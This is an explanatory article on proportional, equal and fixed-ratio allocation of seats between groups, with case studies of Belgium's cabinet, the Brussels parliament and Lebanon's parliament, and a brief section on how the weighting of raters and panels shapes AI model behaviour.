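# Equal or proportional seats: how shared governing bodies, and processes that set AI behaviour, weigh groups

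## Three ways to divide seats between groups

In many countries, two or more large groups that differ in language, religion or ethnicity govern together through shared bodies such as a cabinet or a parliament. They can divide the seats equally, in proportion to each group's size, or by a ratio agreed in a past settlement. Anyone who assembles a body from several groups faces the same choice. It has recently arisen in artificial intelligence (AI), where some developers and researchers ask panels and samples of the public how an AI system should behave and must then decide how much weight to give different people's answers.

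Suppose a country has two groups, A with 60% of the population and B with 40%, and a shared council of ten seats. Under *population-proportional allocation* (proportion, for short), each group's share of the seats matches its share of the population, so A gets six seats and B gets four. Under *parity*, each recognised group gets the same number of seats whatever its size, so A and B get five each. Belgium's cabinet is the usual example. Under a *fixed ratio*, a settlement sets the division of seats, which stays the same when the population changes, as in Lebanon's parliament. If A and B had signed their settlement two generations ago, when A made up 40% of the population, and had divided the seats by population, A would still have four seats and B six, although A is now the larger group.

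The *representation ratio* measures the difference by dividing a group's seat share by its population share. A value of 1 means exact proportion, and a value above 1 means *overrepresentation*, a larger share of the seats than of the population.

| Rule | Seats (A, B) | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | People per seat in A | People per seat in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion | 6, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
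| Parity | 5, 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |
| Fixed ratio | 4, 6 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1,500,000 | about 667,000 |

B has one and a half times as many seats per person as A under parity, and two and a quarter times as many under the old settlement.

Because seats come in whole numbers, the ratios in a small body will rarely be exactly 1. If A's share were 57%, the closest division of ten seats would still be six and four, with ratios of 1.05 and 0.93. That difference comes from rounding and is not a sign of bias.

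The gap between parity and proportion depends on how unequal the groups are. At 50% each, the two rules give the same result. At 90% and 10%, five seats each would give the small group a representation ratio of 5 and the large one a ratio of 0.56. A fixed ratio can start out exactly proportional and drift as populations change. When A and B signed, both had a representation ratio of 1. By the time their populations were equal, A's had fallen to 0.8 and B's had risen to 1.2, with no change in seats. A settlement that permanently fixes the ratio at one to one is also an instance of parity. In practice, fixed ratios and parity usually differ in their justification. Defenders of parity can say that size never mattered, while a ratio of four to six makes little sense without the old census it was based on.

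### Proportionality and two departures from it

Leaders of divided countries have repeatedly adopted rules of this kind. In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (1998) lists eleven countries whose leaders set up what he calls power-sharing, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994, including Lebanon (1943) and Belgium (1970). He finds the same four elements each time: all the important rival groups sit in the government; each group runs as many of its own affairs as possible; representation and public appointments are proportional; and minorities have a formal or informal veto over the most vital matters. He adds that, except in South Africa, the leaders devised these arrangements without copying an earlier case, which he takes as a sign that power-sharing was the rational choice where civil strife threatened.

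That is decent evidence that politicians in difficult situations find power-sharing attractive. It is much weaker evidence that power-sharing works, because the list contains only countries that adopted it, and in one of them, Cyprus, the 1960 arrangement broke down within four years. Lijphart's 1996 article *The Puzzle of Indian Democracy* makes a stronger claim, that power-sharing is necessary, though not sufficient, for democracy in a deeply divided country. India had seemed to be the main counterexample because it was a divided democracy run mainly by majority rule, but Lijphart argued that it had all four elements of power-sharing.

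Lijphart had earlier put India in a different class, however. In a later survey of the field, *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002), he calls that classification an error. He also concedes that scholars have not defined the theory's key concepts very precisely ("consociational" is his older word for power-sharing). For instance, nobody has found a good measure of how divided a society is, which makes it hard to test a claim about what every deeply divided society needs. The description of the four elements, which is what matters for dividing seats, holds up without that claim.

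In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), Lijphart describes how groups use proportionality both to share out civil service posts and public money and to fill the bodies that take decisions. A minority does much better under this system than under winner-takes-all government, because it gets seats and jobs in line with its numbers even though it would lose every straight vote. But a very small group may still have only one or two seats and little else. In his books on power-sharing, Lijphart therefore names two departures from proportionality that protect minorities further. Small groups can be deliberately overrepresented, or they can be given parity, which means overrepresenting a small group until it has as many seats as the large one.

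The 60/40 council is too small and too balanced to show the difference between these, because moving one seat from A to B already produces parity. If the groups' shares are 80% and 20%, proportion gives the small group two of the ten seats, a ratio of 1. Three seats (1.5) or four (2) would overrepresent it short of parity, and parity gives it five (2.5). These are points along one scale, and a country can choose any point on it. The settlement that left B with six of the ten seats goes past parity, so 40% of the people hold most of the seats.

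Lijphart's own advice applies the idea sparingly. Lijphart (2004), *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, recommends a federal chamber that has less power than the lower house and in which the smaller states are "only slightly over-represented". Some federations instead give states equal representation. Lijphart points out that in Australia, where each state elects the same number of senators, this entails "highly unequal and disproportional representation" of the people who live in them.

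Parity and fixed ratios require someone to list the groups before anyone takes a seat. Proportional allocation can do without such a list. In an election by proportional representation, voters sort themselves into parties, so a group that nobody had thought to recognise can win seats if enough people vote for it. Some research on electoral systems aims to keep this advantage while giving small groups extra seats. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* explores ways to do so through election rules, such as a cap on seats, so that no law has to name the groups. Any such method still faces the objection that it violates one person, one vote.

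### Seats, votes and weight

People who argue about representation often treat three questions as one: how many seats a group has, what vote the body needs to make a decision, and how much the group's views count in the result.

A body's *decision rule* is the vote it needs to pass a measure. "Majority rule" can mean several different rules. Lijphart (1991), in *Majority rule in theory and practice*, uses the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's distinction between an absolute majority (more than half), a qualified majority (often two-thirds) and a relative majority, or plurality (the largest bloc, which may be less than half). In the earlier council, where A has six seats and B has four, if each group votes as a bloc, B's power depends on the decision rule even though its number of seats doesn't change. Under an absolute majority rule, A's six votes are enough. A two-thirds rule requires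 seven votes, so A needs one from B. If a measure needs a majority within each group, B can block anything.

Belgium has separate rules for seats and votes. Its cabinet must have equal numbers from the two main language groups, and some laws need an overall majority plus a majority in each language group. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, lists these as separate protections in its *Report on Electoral Rules and Affirmative Action for National Minorities' Participation*. The voting rule would protect the smaller group even if it had few seats. A group's *voting power* is how often its votes can change the result, and it can differ a good deal from the group's seat share.

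In 1977 Lijphart described the ideal as all groups making decisions together with roughly proportional influence, which requires more than proportional seats. The Swiss political scientist Jürg Steiner had already pointed out in 1971 that groups can usually be sure of proportional influence only if they all bargain over the decision. A vote tends to give one side everything, so holding forty per cent of the seats does not give B forty per cent of the influence over each law.

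In a process without seats, a group's influence depends on how its members' opinions are weighted. Suppose a pollster asks people in both groups whether they support a proposal, and 75% of A and 20% of B say yes. If each person counts once, A's answers make up 60% of the total, and support is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 20 = 53%. If each group counts equally, support is the average of 75 and 20, which is 47.5%. Weights in the old settlement's ratio of four to six give 42%. Whether the proposal passes therefore depends on the weights, even though the answers are the same. The three rules for dividing seats can also be used to weight opinions, and the representation ratio can be calculated in the same way, with a group's share of the total weight replacing its share of the seats.

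### How people set a model's behaviour

Both kinds of allocation arise with AI models, particularly the large language models behind chatbots. A developer first trains such a model on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text. The trained model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, which makes it a poor assistant. The developer then trains it further to settle matters such as which requests it refuses and how it handles questions on which people disagree. Two methods for this later stage are relevant here, and developers combine them.

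A *model constitution* is a list of principles, written in ordinary language, that developers use to train or guide a model's behaviour, such as that an answer should not encourage violence or should present several sides of a political dispute. In 2022 the American company Anthropic described a way to train a model on such a list. The developer has the model draft an answer, criticise the draft using one of the principles, and rewrite it, and then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Afterwards a model compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and the developer uses those comparisons to train the model further. Whoever writes the list, or votes on what goes into it, therefore influences a very large number of later answers.

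The other method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses human choices. People called raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score that predicts how much raters would like it. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher scores. Developers commonly give raters written guidelines for judging answers, but the reward model learns from the raters' choices. If raters from A and raters from B prefer different answers, the outcome depends on how many of each there were and how the developer combined their choices.

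A *deliberative panel* is a group of people, usually drawn by lot to fit quotas for things like age, sex and region, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Governments have used such panels for years on questions unrelated to AI. Organisers can divide a panel's seats proportionally, equally or by an inherited ratio, just as a country does with a council. The panel's recommendations might become principles in a constitution, or they might be advice that a company can ignore, in which case even a large share of the seats gives a group very little influence.

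A survey can also inform a constitution, when organisers ask a large sample which principles they support. Surveys and RLHF have no seats to hand out, but their respondents and raters still have some mix of groups, which may be an accident of recruitment. Suppose 1,000 people from the 60/40 country respond, and 700 of them belong to A. Without weighting, A has a representation ratio of 1.17 and B has 0.75, though no one chose these ratios. To restore proportion, the organisers would count each answer from A as 0.86 of an answer and each answer from B as 1.33. For parity, they would use 0.71 and 1.67.

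## Parity between two groups: Belgium's cabinet

About three in five Belgians speak Dutch, and most of the rest speak French. Dutch speakers live mainly in Flanders, in the north. French speakers live mainly in Wallonia, in the south, and in Brussels. Both groups govern together in the federal cabinet, officially called the Council of Ministers.

Article 99 of the constitution, given in English in the Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025), caps the Council at fifteen members. It also requires "an equal number of Dutch-speaking members and French-speaking members", with "the possible exception of the prime minister". The exception allows for an odd number, so a full Council of fifteen has seven ministers from each group and a prime minister who counts towards neither group. In a Council of fourteen, the prime minister has to be one of the seven from his or her own language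 group.

The present government fills all fifteen places. Boursorama's *Impasse budgétaire en Belgique* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists the five parties that have governed together since February 2025. N-VA (Flemish nationalists), Vooruit (socialists) and CD&V (Christian Democrats) are Dutch-speaking, while MR (liberals) and Les Engagés (centrists) are French-speaking. When they took office, each language group had seven ministers, and the prime minister, Bart De Wever of N-VA, was the fifteenth member.

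Calculating representation ratios for this cabinet requires population shares, and the available ones are old. Belgian officials used a ten-yearly language census to decide each municipality's language rules until laws of 1962 and 1963 fixed the language border. *Federal techniques for protecting the rights of linguistic minorities* (Veny and Warnez, 2014) cites a European Commission survey that found 56% Dutch speakers, 38% French speakers and under 1% German speakers. Counting only Dutch and French speakers, the split is about 60 to 40.

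| Population shares (Dutch, French) | Seats counted | Ratio for Dutch speakers | Ratio for French speakers | Weight of one French speaker against one Dutch speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 7 and 7 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 56%, 38% | 7 and 7 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| 60%, 40% | 8 and 7, with De Wever | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.31 |

The choice of survey makes little difference here. Whether to count the prime minister matters more, and the answer depends on who holds the job.

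### What each side got in 1970

French was the language of the Belgian state for most of its first century. As Veny and Warnez recount, the founders wrote the 1831 constitution only in French, and parliament, the courts, the army and the universities worked in French, even in Dutch-speaking areas. Dutch texts of laws gained equal standing only in 1898. When all adult men got an equal vote in the early 1920s, Dutch speakers won a majority in both houses of parliament. French-speaking politicians kept much of their influence for decades. But in the 1960s the language conflict began to split the national parties, and French speakers had good reason to fear that the Dutch-speaking majority would outvote them.

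Parliament revised the constitution in December 1970. Flemish politicians wanted control over their own language and culture, and the revision gave them this by creating three Cultural Communities, one each for Dutch, French and German speakers. The Communities had modest powers at first and later gained others, including education. Walloon politicians, whose region was in recession, wanted to run their own economic policy. The revision also provided for three regions, but disputes over the status of Brussels delayed them for more than ten years.

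In the institutions the two groups still shared, French speakers got three protections against the Dutch-speaking majority: parity in the cabinet, the double majority for the most sensitive laws, and the alarm-bell procedure, which lets one group suspend an ordinary bill. Dutch speakers gave up the advantage of their numbers in the federal cabinet in exchange for removing cultural policy from its control.

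That makes it hard to judge Article 99 by its ratios alone. A Dutch speaker has less weight than a French speaker in choosing federal ministers, but French-speaking Walloons have no say over Flemish schools. The Venice Commission's *Report on Electoral Rules and Affirmative Action for National Minorities' Participation* describes the two groups as "co-dominant" at federal level, although there are fewer French speakers, and notes that parity also applies in judicial bodies and the highest ranks of the administration. Belgian politicians disagree about what to call the smaller group, and Veny and Warnez trace Belgium's failure to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities to this dispute over what "minority" should mean.

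### What the rule leaves out

Article 99's equal-numbers rule covers only the Council of Ministers. Belgian governments can also have state secretaries, who are deputies to ministers. They belong to the government but don't sit in the Council, and Article 104 exempts them from the rule. A prime minister could in principle appoint all of them from one language group.

German speakers have no guaranteed place in the cabinet, although they form one of Belgium's three Communities. If parity covered all three, each would get five of the fifteen ministers. German speakers are under 1% of the population, so their representation ratio would be above 33, which few people would defend. Parity between the two large groups looks reasonable partly because they are not very different in size, and partly because the rule leaves out the third. German speakers instead have their own parliament and one of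 the sixty seats in the Senate.

The constitution divides the 150 seats in the Chamber of Representatives, the more powerful house, between electoral districts by population, with a new count every ten years. At 60% of the population, Dutch speakers would hold about 90 seats, and 76 are enough to pass an ordinary law or replace the government. In the Senate, the constitution fixes the number of senators in each category, and these add up to 35 on the Dutch-speaking side and 24 on the French-speaking side. Belgium uses proportion in one house, a fixed ratio in the other and parity in the cabinet.

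The rule's most important omission is that the seven French-speaking ministers need not come from parties that most French-speaking voters support. Between 2014 and 2018, MR was the only French-speaking party in the federal government and supplied every French-speaking minister, while most French-speaking members of the Chamber sat in opposition. French speakers were overrepresented in that cabinet by number of ministers, but poorly represented by the share of their elected representatives who had agreed to the government.

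### How equal seats become mutual consent

Article 99 contains no rule for how the cabinet makes decisions. If the cabinet decided by majority vote and split along language lines, the ministers would tie seven to seven and the prime minister would cast the deciding vote. Under De Wever, Dutch speakers would win every such vote by eight to seven.

By long-standing convention, Belgian ministers decide by consensus, negotiating until no coalition partner objects strongly enough to leave the government. In practice, equal seats therefore mean that ministers from each language group must consent to a decision.

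Because the cabinet decides by consensus, French speakers would have a veto even with two ministers out of fifteen. Equal numbers also put them in charge of about half the departments, where ministers draft proposals before anyone negotiates over them. If all seven French-speaking ministers resigned, the parity rule would stop the Dutch-speaking parties from filling the places themselves, so they would have to find another French-speaking partner. This protection depends on the French-speaking parties staying united, since one willing party is enough to fill the places, as MR did in 2014.

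In practice, parties hold the power to refuse more than language groups do. De Wever offered the King his resignation on 2 November 2026, after his coalition failed to agree on the 2027 budget. According to The Brussels Times' *Belgian PM De Wever to offer resignation to King after failed budget talks* (2026), Vooruit, CD&V and Les Engagés wanted higher taxes on the wealthiest, while N-VA and MR opposed them. Each side included both Dutch- and French-speaking parties.

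The King refused the resignation. Two weeks later, four parties accepted a new proposal and only Vooruit rejected it, according to The Brussels Times' *De Wever to meet King as parties fail again to agree Belgian budget* (2026). Both French-speaking parties and two of the three Dutch-speaking ones had agreed, but there was still no budget. De Wever then gave himself until 31 December. On 3 December all five parties met without reaching a deal, according to Metro's *Belgische coalitiepartijen weer uiteen zonder oplossing begroting* (2026).

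A budget is a poor test of a safeguard designed for quarrels about language.

### Brussels, where the small group speaks Dutch

The Brussels-Capital Region has 1.2 million inhabitants and its own parliament and government. French is the main language there, and Dutch speakers have guaranteed seats. In *Brussels' broken democracy* (The Brussels Times, July 2026), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs explains how the system works and why he wants to replace it. He describes the Dutch speakers' guarantee as a quid pro quo for the place of French speakers in the federal government. If he is right, each rule depends on the other.

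Voters in Brussels choose between two sets of candidates, called electoral colleges, one French-speaking and one Dutch-speaking. From 1989, when the Brussels parliament was set up, the number of seats each college got depended on how many people voted in it. Since 2004 the parliament has had a fixed 72 French-speaking and 17 Dutch-speaking members.

The government comes closer to parity. It has two ministers from each group, a minister-president who in practice is always a French speaker, and three state secretaries, two of them French-speaking. That makes five French speakers and three Dutch speakers. The two sides take turns choosing their areas of responsibility, with the French speakers going first, according to *White smoke*, a Brussels Times report on the government formed in February 2026.

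How overrepresented Dutch speakers are depends on who is counted. Surveys by the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, which Van Parijs cites, found that Dutch was the only native language of 6% of adults in 2024. Including those who grew up with Dutch and another language raises the share to 12%, down from 19% in 2000. A Flemish reply to him in The Brussels Times, *How more Dutch speakers can fix Brussels' broken democracy*, argues that only Belgian citizens should count, since only they can vote for the regional parliament. It cites a study by the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles that puts Dutch speakers at 15.8% of the electorate.

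| Measure of the Dutch-speaking share | Share | Ratio in parliament (17 of 89 seats) | Ratio among the four ministers (2 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only native language is Dutch | 6% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Dutch alone or with another native language | 12% | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Belgian electorate | 15.8% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Votes in the Dutch-speaking college, 2024 | 17% | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The electorate seems the fairest basis for judging a parliament, and on that basis the seats are only modestly out of proportion. The ministerial posts are further out of proportion. Even on the most favourable measure, the ratio for Dutch speakers in Brussels is more than twice that of French speakers in the federal cabinet. The rule is nearly the same in both places, but Dutch speakers in Brussels are a much smaller group than French speakers in Belgium.

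### The 613 days

A Brussels government also needs a majority in each language group of the parliament, which means 37 of the 72 French-speaking members and 9 of the 17 Dutch-speaking ones. After the election of June 2024, the parties took 613 days to meet that condition.

A majority was easier to form on the French-speaking side. MR had 20 seats, and once the socialist PS agreed to join MR and Les Engagés, the three had a clear majority. On the Dutch-speaking side, the outgoing partners Groen (greens), Vooruit and Anders (liberals) had four, two and two seats, one short of the nine they needed. CD&V could have supplied the missing seat, but there were only three posts for Dutch speakers, and it refused to support a government in which it had no post.

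Bringing in Team Fouad Ahidar, a new party with three seats, would have allowed a coalition of three parties, one for each post. MR ruled it out. Anders then offered to support the government without a post if N-VA joined, but PS refused to govern with N-VA. In February 2026, CD&V agreed to support the government from outside and Anders dropped its condition. The same seven parties had already tried to form this government three times.

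French-speaking parties issued two of the vetoes, both against parties elected by the Dutch-speaking college. The rule gives Dutch speakers the right to consent, but they could not freely choose who would consent for them, because the two halves of the coalition have to accept each other.

Under an ordinary majority rule, MR, PS and Les Engagés could have chosen among several small partners, since on Van Parijs's figures they had 44 of the 89 seats, one short of a majority. The *White smoke* report gave them 46, which would have let them govern with no Dutch-speaking party. The requirement of two majorities prevented that, as its designers intended. It also meant that the refusal of a party with a single seat could block the formation of a government.

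Van Parijs blames the electoral system. Eight of the fourteen lists that won seats ran in the Dutch-speaking college, where they shared seventeen seats. The Flemish reply calls the episode a "perfect political storm". It points out that parties normally reach a deal within a month or two under the same system, and that this negotiation took twice as long as all the earlier ones since 1989 combined. The region's deficit had reached 25%, municipal elections were approaching, the federal talks were going badly and several parties had internal power struggles.

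The reply is reasonable, because a rule in force for decades cannot by itself explain one unusually long delay. The federal government had its own deadlock of 541 days in 2010 and 2011, according to Blick's *Accord pour un gouvernement régional à Bruxelles*, although it did not formally need a majority in each language group. But fragmentation in the Dutch-speaking college is likely to last, and each additional party there makes it harder to assemble nine seats. The rule and the fragmentation together explain more than either does alone.

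### What Belgians object to

The simplest complaint about Article 99 is that it gives a French speaker about one and a half times the weight of a Dutch speaker. The usual Belgian reply is that the rule is part of a bargain in which Dutch speakers have a majority in the Chamber, their own Community and a guaranteed place in Brussels. This reply works better as an explanation of why politicians accepted the rule than as an argument that it is fair to a voter born after 1970.

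Many Flemish nationalists would rather give the shared government fewer powers than change the number of ministers in it. In September 2026, De Wever told a parliamentary committee that Belgium could manage one more round of budget cuts before deeper state reform became unavoidable, according to The Brussels Times' *'Belgium will never get out of trouble'* (2026). If more powers went to the regions, French speakers could keep half the cabinet and still lose influence, because the cabinet would have less to decide. Politicians in several parties on both sides of the language border have instead argued for returning some powers to the federal level, because they consider the present division inefficient.

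In Brussels, the main objection is that the two language groups no longer match the voters. Voters may choose either college, whatever language they speak. A party needs 5% of a college's vote to win seats, which in 2024 meant roughly 4,000 votes in the Dutch-speaking college and nearly 20,000 in the French-speaking one. Team Fouad Ahidar won its three seats in the Dutch-speaking college with 18,345 votes, most of them from French speakers, and would have won none with that total in the French-speaking college.

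French speakers also have good reason to vote in the Dutch-speaking college, because it helps choose the politicians in charge of Dutch-language schools, where 73% of pupils now speak no Dutch at home, up from 21% in 1989. By the reply's estimate, about 34,000 French speakers voted in the Dutch-speaking college in 2024. Since 5% of the college's vote was a little over 4,000, that would be about two in five of its votes. The guarantee secures seats for Dutch-speaking politicians, but Dutch-speaking voters only partly decide who fills them.

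Van Parijs would merge the colleges and allow bilingual lists. Each candidate's official language would be the one on his or her identity card. If the results differed from the 72–17 split, a correction would move seats to candidates of the language that fell short.

The Flemish reply cites the council that Brussels elected in 1971 from bilingual lists with quotas for each language. The FDF, a party that defended French speakers, filled Dutch-speaking places with French speakers who had changed the language on their identity cards. Flemings called them "false Flemings", and the council never worked properly in its eighteen years. The reply's author prefers to keep separate colleges and lower the French-speaking threshold, which would remove most of the incentive for new parties to run on the Dutch-speaking side.

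With separate colleges, outsiders can vote on who fills the small group's seats, and with bilingual lists they can fill those seats themselves. Van Parijs's version would make it harder for candidates to change identity, since they would choose their language permanently, but it would not stop them from choosing strategically the first time. The reply's other objection, that Flemish parties would become junior partners on French-dominated lists, would still apply if every candidate chose honestly.

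DéFI, a French-speaking party, complains of an imbalance between the two language groups in the rules for recognising party groups in the Brussels parliament. The party's text on electoral reform has been pending since September 2024, according to BX1's *DéFI dénonce une paralysie du Parlement bruxellois*.

These rules are hard to change. Amending Article 99 takes at least two-thirds of the votes in parliament, more than Dutch speakers have on their own. A federal law sets the make-up of the Brussels parliament, and changing it takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority in each language group, so either the Dutch-speaking or the French-speaking members of the federal parliament can block any change to the seventeen seats.

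## A ratio fixed by settlement: Lebanon's parliament

Lebanon divides the seats in its parliament by religion. The state recognises eighteen religious groups, usually called sects. Twelve are Christian, the largest being the Maronite Church, an Eastern church in communion with Rome. Five are Muslim. The main ones are Sunni and Shia, and the seat rules also count the Druze, whose faith grew out of Shia Islam, as Muslim. The eighteenth group, the Jewish community, has no seat. From independence in 1943 until civil war began in 1975, parliament had six Christian deputies for every five Muslim ones. Since the Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended the war, the rule has been an equal split between Christians and Muslims.

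### How six to five came about

The ratio is less closely tied to the 1932 census than the usual explanation suggests. Country Studies, for example, says the ratio came from that census. France governed Lebanon under a League of Nations mandate at the time, and Lebanon has not held a census since. According to Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, residents in 1932 were almost evenly divided, at 50.0% Christian and 48.7% Muslim. Another 255,000 people had emigrated, 85% of them Christian, so the size of the Christian majority depended on which emigrants counted as Lebanese.

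| Who counts in 1932 | Christians | Muslims | Ratio for Christians at 6:5 | Ratio for Muslims at 6:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 50.0% | 48.7% | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| Residents and recent emigrants (government figures) | 53.3% | 45.5% | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Residents and all emigrants | 58.5% | 40.4% | 0.93 | 1.12 |

Christian leaders wanted to include all emigrants, arguing that they were citizens who had brought the country wealth. Muslim leaders replied that most of them paid no tax in Lebanon. Under the government's compromise, emigrants who had left before 30 August 1924, when the French created Lebanese nationality, could become citizens only if they came back for good. That left out most of them and produced the figures in the middle row.

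Both sides also disputed the count of residents. Muslim leaders objected that officials had registered Armenian refugees as Lebanese, while the Maronite patriarch objected to Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians on the lists. The census included about 32,000 Armenians, and without them Muslim residents would have outnumbered Christian ones.

The ratio came out of a dispute in 1943. Ayoub Tabet, whom the French had appointed head of state to organise elections, counted emigrants who had claimed Lebanese nationality and gave Christians 32 seats and Muslims 22. Muslim leaders threatened a boycott. The Egyptian prime minister and the French general in charge of the region agreed on 29 and 24. Edward Spears, the British representative, then suggested six to five, or 30 and 25, until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants.

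That summer the Maronite leader Béchara al-Khoury and the Sunni leader Riad al-Solh made a wider unwritten agreement, the National Pact. By convention the president is a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Al-Khoury became president and repeatedly postponed the census, and the temporary ratio lasted until 1989. Jaulin concludes that politicians can shape population figures to fit a political agreement. The table supports this, since including the emigrants politicians chose to count makes the six-to-five ratio look almost exactly proportional.

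### The ratio before the war

Over the next three decades the chamber changed size but kept the six-to-five ratio. *The Distribution of Power in the Lebanese Parliament Revisited* (Diss and Steffen, 2017) lists chambers of 55, 77, 44, 66 and finally 99 seats, all multiples of eleven, so the seats could always be divided exactly. Meanwhile Muslims, with higher birth rates and less emigration, became the majority. By the 1960s many Muslims were dissatisfied with the constitution, but the reforms of that decade kept the ratio.

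Diss and Steffen report that most political scientists regard this mismatch as one of the main causes of the war. It was probably not the largest grievance on its own, since the presidency mattered at least as much. The Maronite president chose the prime minister and the cabinet and presided over its meetings. Armed Palestinian groups based in Lebanon and the rivalries of neighbouring states also pushed the country towards war, and no division of seats could have removed them. The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, thinks writers on Lebanon are too preoccupied with population figures, since the country has never been a simple majority system.

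But the ratio let anyone who believed that Muslims were the majority express the grievance in numbers, as 54 Christian deputies to 45 Muslim ones.

### From 99 seats to 128

In 1989 the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, and agreed to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims. Accounts differ on the number of seats. Diss and Steffen describe a single increase from 99 to 128 under the agreement. Wehbe (2017), in *Number of Lebanese deputies*, a report for the broadcaster LBCI, also says the agreement set 128 seats, but divides them into 54 for Christians and 54 for Muslims, which makes 108.

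The chronology in Peace Accords Matrix's *Legislative Branch Reform* resolves the discrepancy. The negotiators agreed on 108 seats, deputies amended the constitution to match in 1990, and a 1991 law allocated the nine new seats, all to Muslims. In 1992 the government raised the total to 128, in time for the first election in twenty years, so voters have never elected a 108-seat chamber. Wehbe attributes the second increase to Syria, then the dominant power in Lebanon, which wanted room for its allies. Diss and Steffen expected a rise to 134 seats in 2022, but the chamber still had 128 members in March 2026.

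The negotiators gave Christians and Muslims equal representation by adding nine Muslim seats, which raised the Muslim total from 45 to 54 and left the Christian total at 54. Another twenty seats, added in 1992, went ten to each side. The Christian share of the chamber fell only from 54.5% to 50%, but the change mattered because ordinary laws need a simple majority. Before the war, Christian deputies could in principle have passed a law alone, and since 1992 neither faith has been able to.

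### Equal halves, proportional shares

Article 24 of the constitution gives Christians and Muslims equal representation, and gives the sects within each faith proportional representation. The table compares the seats with population estimates from the US State Department's 2023 report on religious freedom. "Ratio within its half" compares a sect's share of its faith's 64 seats with its share of that faith's citizens.

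| Sect | Seats, 1960–72 | Seats since 1992 | Share of citizens | Ratio within its half | Ratio in whole chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 30 | 34 | 16.0% | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| Greek Orthodox | 11 | 14 | 7.6% | 0.88 | 1.43 |
| Other Christians | 13 | 16 | 6.9% | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| Sunni | 20 | 27 | 31.2% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Shia | 19 | 27 | 32.2% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Druze | 6 | 8 | 5.5% | 1.58 | 1.14 |
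| Alawite | 0 | 2 | under 0.6% | at least 3.6 | at least 2.6 |

Within each half, the large sects have close to their proportional share of seats. Maronites, for example, are 52.5% of Christians and have 53% of the Christian seats. The biggest departures are among the smallest sects, which have a seat or two that they might not get under strict proportionality. Across the whole chamber, every Christian group is overrepresented, while Sunnis and Shias have about two-thirds of their proportional share. The Druze have more than their proportional share because they are overrepresented within the Muslim half by more than that half is underrepresented in the chamber.

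Parity between Christians and Muslims is easier to accept because the seats within each faith are divided in proportion. If seats were instead split equally among the eleven categories that have their own, each would have eleven or twelve, and the Alawites, who are less than 1% of citizens, would have about as many deputies as the Maronites. How much parity distorts representation therefore depends on the level at which a country applies it.

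### Who votes for a reserved seat

Only members of a seat's assigned sect can stand for it, but voters of every sect in the district help fill it. Until 2017 a voter could vote for all the seats in the district. Picard calculated that Muslim voters elected most of the Christian deputies after districts were redrawn in 1992 and 1996. In her view, this stopped the Christian deputies, who held half the seats, from working as a blocking minority.

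Under the present law, voters choose a list of candidates and can give one preference vote to a person on it. The encyclopedia entry *2028 Lebanese general election* explains that lists win seats in proportion to their votes, and that preference votes and sect quotas then decide which candidates take them. West Bekaa–Rachaya, for instance, has six seats: two for Sunni deputies and one each for a Shia, a Druze, a Maronite and a Greek Orthodox deputy. Once two Sunni candidates have won, a third loses even if he has more preference votes than the Maronite who gets in.

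Holding half the seats gives Christians a representation ratio of 1.64 on the 2023 estimate, but this does not mean that a Christian's vote counts for 1.64 votes. Voters of different sects on the same electoral roll have the same say over every seat in their district. The ratio measures how many deputies are Christian, and those deputies may owe their seats to non-Christian voters, much as French speakers help to elect Dutch-speaking members in Brussels.

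The main Christian parties wanted to change this before the election planned for 2013. They backed the Orthodox proposal, under which people would vote only for candidates of their own sect. *Lebanon, by the Numbers*, an essay published by Stanford University's democracy centre, CDDRL, objected that this would make votes more unequal. On the 2023 estimates, Christians, with 30.5% of citizens, would choose 64 deputies and Muslims, with 69.3%, would choose the other 64, so a Christian vote would weigh about 2.3 times as much as a Muslim one. The proposal would also have made the reserved seats a much stronger protection, since only members of a sect could have chosen its deputies.

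### Estimates in place of a census

All these ratios rest on figures that outsiders cannot check. The US State Department takes its estimates from Statistics Lebanon, a private polling firm. Its founder, Rabih Haber, told The Nation for *The World's Most Dangerous Census* that the firm had counted every citizen, village by village, but he refused to share the data. The firm estimated that Shias were 20.6% of citizens in the State Department's *2014 Report on International Religious Freedom*, against 32.2% in 2023. Births cannot explain so large a rise in nine years, so some of it must come from method or error.

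Other counts differ partly because they cover different people. The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* uses the register of citizens, which includes emigrants. L'Orient Today's *Muslims, including Syrian refugees, make up 67.8% of Lebanon's population* reports that the Pew Research Center counted everyone living in the country in 2020, including Syrian refugees.

| Estimate | Who counts | Christian share | Ratio for Christians | Ratio for everyone else |
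|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Monthly, 2006 | Registered citizens | 35.3% | 1.42 | 0.77 |
| US State Department, 2014 | Citizens | 35.5% | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| US State Department, 2023 | Citizens | 30.5% | 1.64 | 0.72 |
| Pew, 2020 | All residents | 27.9% | 1.79 | 0.69 |

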